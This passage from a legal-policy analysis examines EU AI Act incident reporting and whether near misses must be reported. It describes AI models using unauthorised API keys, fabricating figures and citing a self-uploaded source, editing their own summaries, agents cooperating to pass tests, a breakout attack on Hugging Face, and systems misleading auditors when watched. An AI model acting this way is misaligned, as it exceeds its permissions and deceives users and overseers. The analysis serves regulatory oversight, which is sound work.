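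Virkkunen said the requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. These subjects match the duties in Article 55 to evaluate models, reduce systemic risks and keep models secure, but she did not list reporting. The Commission may request information simply to assess a provider's compliance, so a request does not mean that it suspects a breach. The investigation covers the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three intrusions. Constantin does not name DseWiki or RubyGems among the incidents.

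According to Stegmüller, the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no sanction as of mid-October. On 30 November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as the ones who decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

### How much a filing proves

OpenAI's notification about Hugging Face does not prove that the reporting duty covered the event, because a company may also report when it is unsure or wants a good relationship with its regulator. When OpenAI notified the Commission in July, the AI Office was days away from gaining its enforcement powers, and the attack was about to become the best-known AI incident of the year. A careful lawyer would have advised reporting it even while thinking that the Article 2(8) exclusion probably applied. Reporting is also easier under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, because a report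 is not treated as an admission of wrongdoing.

The Commission's acceptance of a report also does not show that the report was mandatory. Regnier spoke of a notification and an incident report, but never of a *serious* incident, and an authority has no reason to refuse information it wants. The official who said in October that the Act became applicable after the escape went further than anyone else at the Commission, but that remark concerns whether the Act applied at all and does not identify an outcome. An anonymous comment to the press would also carry little weight in court.

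The filings are also a limited record of what happened. GovAI notes that the EU regime does not require an independent external investigation, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance observed in the summer that almost everything known about the Hugging Face attack came from the company responsible. If the Commission classifies the event, it may have to rely largely on facts OpenAI selected, unless its requests for information produce more.

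Regnier's remark in September that the Commission had seen "many losses of control recently" does not help classify the incidents either. Loss of control is one of the systemic risks that signatories of the Code must manage, but Article 3(49) does not list it as an outcome. An event can therefore be a clear example of the danger that Article 55 was written to address without being a serious incident.

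OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in but apparently not the wiki and RubyGems incidents. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting the reporting duty relatively restrictively, since Hugging Face seems to be the gravest of its known incidents. That is a fair inference about the company's behaviour, but the interpretation may also be correct, because reporting only the break-in is close to what the Commission's guidelines call for. If OpenAI had followed only the four outcomes in the Act, it might not have reported Hugging Face either.

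The Commission's silence on whether OpenAI should have reported the two events supports no firm conclusion. It may still be gathering facts, or it may prefer to begin with the case in which a company was hacked. It also has a practical reason to keep quiet. If it said that DseWiki was not a serious incident, every provider would infer that similar conduct need not be reported, and if it said that DseWiki was one, it would have to name an outcome that it led to.

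## Whether near misses should be reportable, and what the Act already does about them

OpenAI probably had no duty to report what its agents did on DseWiki, where thousands of them helped each other through tests for seven weeks without causing demonstrable harm. Whether the law should require such reports is a separate question. People who would keep the harm requirement argue that authorities have limited time and that other duties in the Act already address dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet. The second argument is fairly good for high-risk systems but poor for general-purpose models.

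### How much a harm filter saves

In paragraph 25 of its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, the Commission defends the focus on serious incidents on the grounds that it spares authorities reports they don't need. Reports of near misses could indeed overwhelm an authority. If a national authority has ten people who each examine two reports a day, it can get through 4,400 in a year of 220 working days. If high-risk systems in that country cause 1,000 serious incidents a year, with 30 near misses for each, the authority would receive 31,000 reports a year, or about seven years' work.

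But this justifies filtering reports by seriousness, and a near miss can be serious. An authority doesn't need to know that a clerk corrected one misfiled CV, but if an operator blocks a command that would have wrecked a town's water pumps, the authority has almost as much reason to know as if the pumps had failed. Even a near miss that calls for no action may be worth knowing about, because repeated near misses from the same product can form a pattern. The Commission's first aim in paragraph 2 is to spot "potentially harmful patterns" early.

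Many people can be harmed before an incident is reported. AFME's *Consultation Response* (2025), from an association of banks and other firms in wholesale financial markets, describes a recruitment system built on another company's general-purpose model. An update to the model introduces a bias, and the system starts to mark down one group of candidates. If 200 employers use systems built on that model and each wrongly rejects five people a day, there will have been 15,000 wrongful rejections by the time a first report arrives on day 15.

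Suppose one employer tests every update before using it and finds the bias on the first morning. Its discovery could protect applicants at the other 199 employers, but it hasn't rejected anyone, so it has no serious incident to report. If the duty to report depends on harm, reports come from customers that didn't test the update.

A better defence of the exclusion is that harm is easier to recognise than deception. An employer can count the people it rejected, but it is much harder to decide whether a false explanation was deceptive conduct or an ordinary bug, or how close an event came to causing harm. Still, the present test is harder to apply than this suggests. AFME, which wants fewer reports, finds the combination of "likely to be causal" and indirect causation confusing, and asks for objective criteria for "large scale".

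A duty to report near misses could also discourage testing if each report brings an investigation, because companies that test their systems thoroughly will find more near misses than those that don't. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States. They count near misses as incidents, but they also find that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs. People report their mistakes more readily to someone who can't fine them. The Commission wants both early warning and accountability from Article 73, so adding near misses to the same duty might produce fewer useful warnings than expected.

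### What the consultation produced

None of the consultation respondents described here asked the Commission to make near misses reportable, which may have more to do with the form than with their opinions. The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* asked for practical examples of incidents that providers will have to report, and for issues to clarify. For each listed outcome, respondents could agree or disagree with the Commission's examples, and had 500 characters to explain a disagreement. Because of this limit, Pandit (2025) published an expanded version of the AI Accountability Lab's answers in *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance*. The Commission plans to summarise the responses in aggregate, without quoting anyone.

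Industry mostly asked for a narrower or clearer duty. BSA (2025), which speaks for software companies, wants proportionality in what qualifies as a serious incident, and its summary of its submission doesn't mention near misses. AFME doesn't mention them either. It wants the guidance to explain what is *not* reportable, and it wants firms to "report once". Deployers would then not have to report an incident the provider had already reported, and the exemption for incidents covered by other laws would extend to fundamental rights.

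AFME justifies that last request by saying it can't identify any incident that financial-sector law, the Cyber Resilience Act and the GDPR would all miss, apart from fundamental-rights infringements, and that reports of those would duplicate GDPR reports. It is wrong about the GDPR, because Article 33 requires a report of a personal data breach, which means a breach of security that exposes, alters or destroys personal data. A model update that makes a recruitment system biased, as in AFME's own example, is not a security breach. Without the AI Act, the employer may have no incident to report to anyone, even after the system has rejected candidates.

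Among researchers and civil society, Fernández Ashman and colleagues come closest to discussing near misses. They describe Russian propaganda that several AI models repeated as fact, which they think can erode collective interests "without a single 'harm' occurring". But they mean that the damage is real and hard to see, whereas a near miss causes no damage.

Their request for confidential channels through which users, academics and whistleblowers can report would do more for near misses. Outside researchers published the findings on DseWiki and the allegations about RubyGems, and a channel for outsiders does not depend on how the company views its own conduct. The Act already lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about an infringement (Article 85), and it extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report one (Article 87). But a researcher who sees a near miss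 may not be able to point to any infringement.

### Duties that do not wait for harm

Several provisions apply before any listed outcome has occurred. Those for high-risk systems impose duties, while Articles 90 to 93 give the authorities powers they may choose not to use.

| Provision | Who acts | Trigger | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20(2), with Article 79(1) | Provider of a high-risk system | It becomes aware that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | The market surveillance authority, and any body that certified the system |
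| Article 26(5) | Deployer | It has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may result in such a risk | The provider or distributor, and the authority |
| Article 72 | Provider | None, because monitoring lasts as long as the system does | Nobody, unless an authority asks |
| Article 90 | Scientific Panel | It has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level | The AI Office |
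| Articles 91 to 93 | Commission and AI Office | Doubts about compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate or reduce | The Commission and the AI Office |

#### Providers that discover a risk

Article 20(2) is the provision that best supports the defenders' case. It requires a provider that becomes aware of a risk to investigate the causes immediately and inform the authority. Article 79(1) takes its definition of risk from the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, which covers products with "the potential to affect adversely" certain interests beyond a degree that is reasonable and acceptable in normal or foreseeable use. Like "might" in the Commission's original definition of a serious incident, "potential" includes harm that has not happened.

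The recruitment system with the hidden postcode weighting seems to meet this test, because it was already on the market and would have screened out applicants from one ethnic group. From December 2027, the provider will therefore probably have to tell the authority about the risk, even without a serious incident. Fixing the weighting the same afternoon would not remove this duty. The provider has to inform the authority of any corrective action taken, so the legislator evidently expected some providers to act before reporting.

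If the hidden criterion was harmless, such as the length of the CV, the only possible source of risk is the false answer itself. Any feature that explains rankings will sometimes be wrong, and one wrong explanation is probably within what is "reasonable and acceptable". The case for a risk is much stronger if the system gives auditors a different account whenever it recognises an audit, because nobody can then rule out discrimination by questioning the system. The provider could still argue that no right is in danger until a harmful criterion appears. So Article 20(2) covers deception that hides a danger, but it may not apply when the hidden criterion is harmless, even though the two cases look the same from outside.

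The provider itself judges whether a risk is acceptable, and one that would rather not report can usually find some reason to say it is. The duty to report also applies only once the provider "becomes aware" of the risk. Article 20(1) sets a lower threshold, "reason to consider" that a system breaks the Act's rules, but it only requires the provider to correct the system and tell its customers and distributors.

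Article 79(1) covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it leaves out near misses that threatened only property or the environment, such as a system almost ruining a warehouse full of spare pumps. It does cover the waterworks, because cutting off a town's water would endanger people's health.

Information about a risk may also stay with the authority that receives it. Authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, but for a risk, Article 79(3) requires them to inform the Commission and other Member States only if, after an evaluation, they consider that the non-compliance extends beyond their own territory. If eight authorities each learn of one misleading recruitment system and each considers it a local problem, the pattern may go unnoticed.

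Article 20(2) also lacks Article 73's rule on preserving evidence, so a provider may retrain a system that deceived its auditors and then report that it has done so. AFME wants to narrow Article 73's rule to changes that "may significantly affect" an evaluation, because software updates are a normal part of dealing with an incident. Narrowing the rule would be risky in cases where a system has behaved deceptively.

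In two respects, though, the duty to report risks is stricter than the duty to report serious incidents. First, the partial exemptions in Article 73(9) and (10) limit only the notification of serious incidents. As the Act is worded, the provider of a diagnostic system may therefore have to tell the AI Act's authorities that the system could injure patients, but not that it has injured one. Second, Article 99(4) sets an EU-wide maximum fine for breaches of the provider duties in Article 16, which include the duty to report risks under Article 20, but oddly does not mention the duty to report serious incidents under Article 73.

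#### Deployers and monitoring

Article 26(5) sets a lower threshold for deployers. An employer with "reason to consider" that its recruitment system may present a risk must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. The careful employer that found the bias on the first morning must therefore already report it, even though a test based on harm would not require a report.

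The same sentence requires the employer to suspend use of the system. For a company in the middle of hiring 300 people, recording a suspicion therefore means a costly interruption. The duty also depends on the employer using the system according to its instructions, so an employer that has ignored them can argue that the duty doesn't apply. In paragraphs 47 and 48 of its draft, the Commission explains what deployers must do about serious incidents but omits the rest of Article 26(5). An employer that relied on the draft alone could conclude that it has no duty before harm occurs.

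Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform, so that they can check whether the systems still meet the Act's requirements. That data should include any harmless deception the provider notices. But the provider doesn't have to send the data to anyone, and a monitoring system can miss the same deception as the people who rely on it. If the benefits system from the earlier example writes the monthly report on its own errors, and the provider monitors by reading that report, the provider's data will show no problems.

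#### General-purpose models

Article 20(2) has no counterpart for general-purpose models. A provider that discovers its model deceiving evaluators must assess and reduce any systemic risk, but the Act doesn't require it to tell the AI Office before a serious incident happens. Signatories of the Code of Practice may have to update their Model Reports, while other providers can wait until they are asked for information.

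Articles 90 to 93 give the authorities ways to look into near misses. Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a reasoned alert. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, with fines for misleading answers. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can even request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model. None of these powers depends on a listed outcome, so deception that harmed no one could lead to the use of all of them. One serious case might be enough for an alert, but restricting a model would take more. The testing exemption may also put unreleased models outside these powers.

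But if a model cheats in an internal evaluation and only the company has the logs, the panel has no reason to suspect a problem. The defenders' reply therefore fails for the systems where it matters most, because the company decides whether anyone else learns of the danger.

The Commission could partly fix this by asking every provider of a model with systemic risk for its record of near misses, say every six months. Article 91 allows requests for information needed to assess compliance, and a provider's near misses are surely relevant to whether it assesses systemic risks properly. Providers might object to a standing request made without any suspicion of non-compliance, and a court might agree that only legislation can create a regular reporting duty. A first round of requests would be easier to defend. The Commission can also approach providers informally. In September, a spokesperson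 told Euractiv that it was in contact with OpenAI and other developers about planned changes to alignment and control techniques.

### What guidance could change and what needs an amendment

The easiest improvement for high-risk systems is for the Commission to explain Article 20(2) in guidelines on the Act's practical implementation, which it can issue under Article 96. A few examples would settle many doubts. The Commission could say, for instance, that a system which misleads auditors about the basis of its decisions normally presents a risk to fundamental rights until the provider shows otherwise. It could also add the missing part of Article 26(5) to the final guidance on incidents. Neither change requires an amendment to the Act, but the guidance would not bind a court.

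Guidance can't turn a near miss into a serious incident. Restoring "might have led or might lead" to Article 3(49) would take an amendment by Parliament and the Council. The restored wording would cover more today than it would have in 2021, because the definition now includes the fundamental-rights outcome. The engineer's discovery would therefore be reportable under Article 73. The wording would probably reach general-purpose models too, since the Commission applies the same four outcomes to them. But every near miss would then trigger the full Article 73 procedure. An amendment limited to "might have led" would at least spare providers from reporting every known bug.

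A second tier of lighter reports fits the evidence from other industries better. It could use the OECD's term "AI hazard", which the Commission mentions in its draft but doesn't use. Providers could send a short summary of their near misses every quarter. With 400 providers, the authority with ten staff would receive 1,600 summaries a year on top of its 1,000 serious incidents, well within the 4,400 documents it can examine. This answers most of the objection in paragraph 25.

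Making the summaries compulsory would need an amendment, as would any promise that authorities won't fine a provider for what it reveals in them, but a voluntary channel would not. Wei and Heim describe at least eight voluntary programmes at the US aviation regulator, for groups such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. They also cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported there. That figure is encouraging, but it makes voluntary reporting look more promising for AI than it is. Wildlife collisions are rarely anyone's fault, and several people can see a dead bird on a runway, whereas a provider whose system misled an auditor may well be at fault and may be the only one able to see what happened.

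### OpenAI's voluntary framework

Voluntary disclosure by companies needs no change in the law. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI thought it "past time" to define standards for sharing unexpected behaviour. The article also points out that misalignment with no security incident and no measurable harm falls into a gap in the EU's Code. OpenAI then published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, together with six reports.

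According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. This definition doesn't require harm, so it covers nearly everything that Article 3(49) leaves out. Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases have no fixed timetable.

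This reverses the order in the Act, where the gravest incidents have some of the shortest deadlines. Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that the Hugging Face attack would have gone into the category for large investigations, so the framework would have set no date for publishing the company's worst known incident. This is partly excusable, because publishing details of a break-in too early can harm the victim. But a regulator can receive information in confidence long before the public does, and a framework for publication doesn't provide for that. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* mentions plans for a mechanism for reporting to the US government, and for more objective disclosure criteria drawn up with regulators and other developers.

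Until those criteria exist, OpenAI decides what to publish. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that technical staff make the decision after an employee flags a case. The company's record so far is mixed. OpenAI says it observed the six cases in the last six months, but NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* dates the earliest to October 2025, about 11 months before publication. NDTV also reports OpenAI's reasons for not disclosing the wiki case, which were that it was not a security incident and that it resembled behaviour the company had already reported. For early warning, that resemblance is a reason to report the case, because it shows a pattern when known behaviour recurs on somebody else's website and involves thousands of agents.

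Reports under Article 73 go to authorities. Public reports have one advantage, which is that other developers can read them and check their own models. For example, ITPro counts 27 instances of edited summaries in a single case at OpenAI, so a company that had never thought to look for models rewriting their own instructions can now check for it.

### A list of reportable behaviours

The six cases also help test another proposal, which would list certain behaviours and require a report whenever one occurs, whatever the result. In one case that ITPro describes, a model that needed earnings figures searched for exposed API keys, the access codes for software services, and used them without authorisation. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and attributed them to the source the user had requested. In another, a model had used code to answer a question about the size of lakes.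 When the user asked for a source, it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that.

Both models deceived a user, and neither is known to have hurt anyone. A list entry such as "misleads a user about its sources" would cover both cases, along with a vast number of ordinary chatbot errors. "Uses credentials that nobody gave it" would cover only the first case, which is the one a regulator would want to hear about. A list therefore works best for concrete acts that leave a trace, such as using someone else's credentials, switching off logs or copying model weights. It works less well for deception, because somebody has to judge what impression the system gave and whether it mattered. The legislator would also have to decide whether 27 edited summaries require one report or 27, and keep updating the list as new kinds of misbehaviour appear.

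Making a list of near misses reportable for high-risk systems would require amending the Act, because Article 3(49) covers only incidents that lead to one of four outcomes. For general-purpose models, the Commission has already added serious cybersecurity breaches through guidance. It could try to add "disabling human oversight" or "falsifying a safety evaluation" the same way. But the further these additions move from the four outcomes, the more easily a provider could argue in court that the Commission is creating a new duty instead of explaining the one in Article 55.
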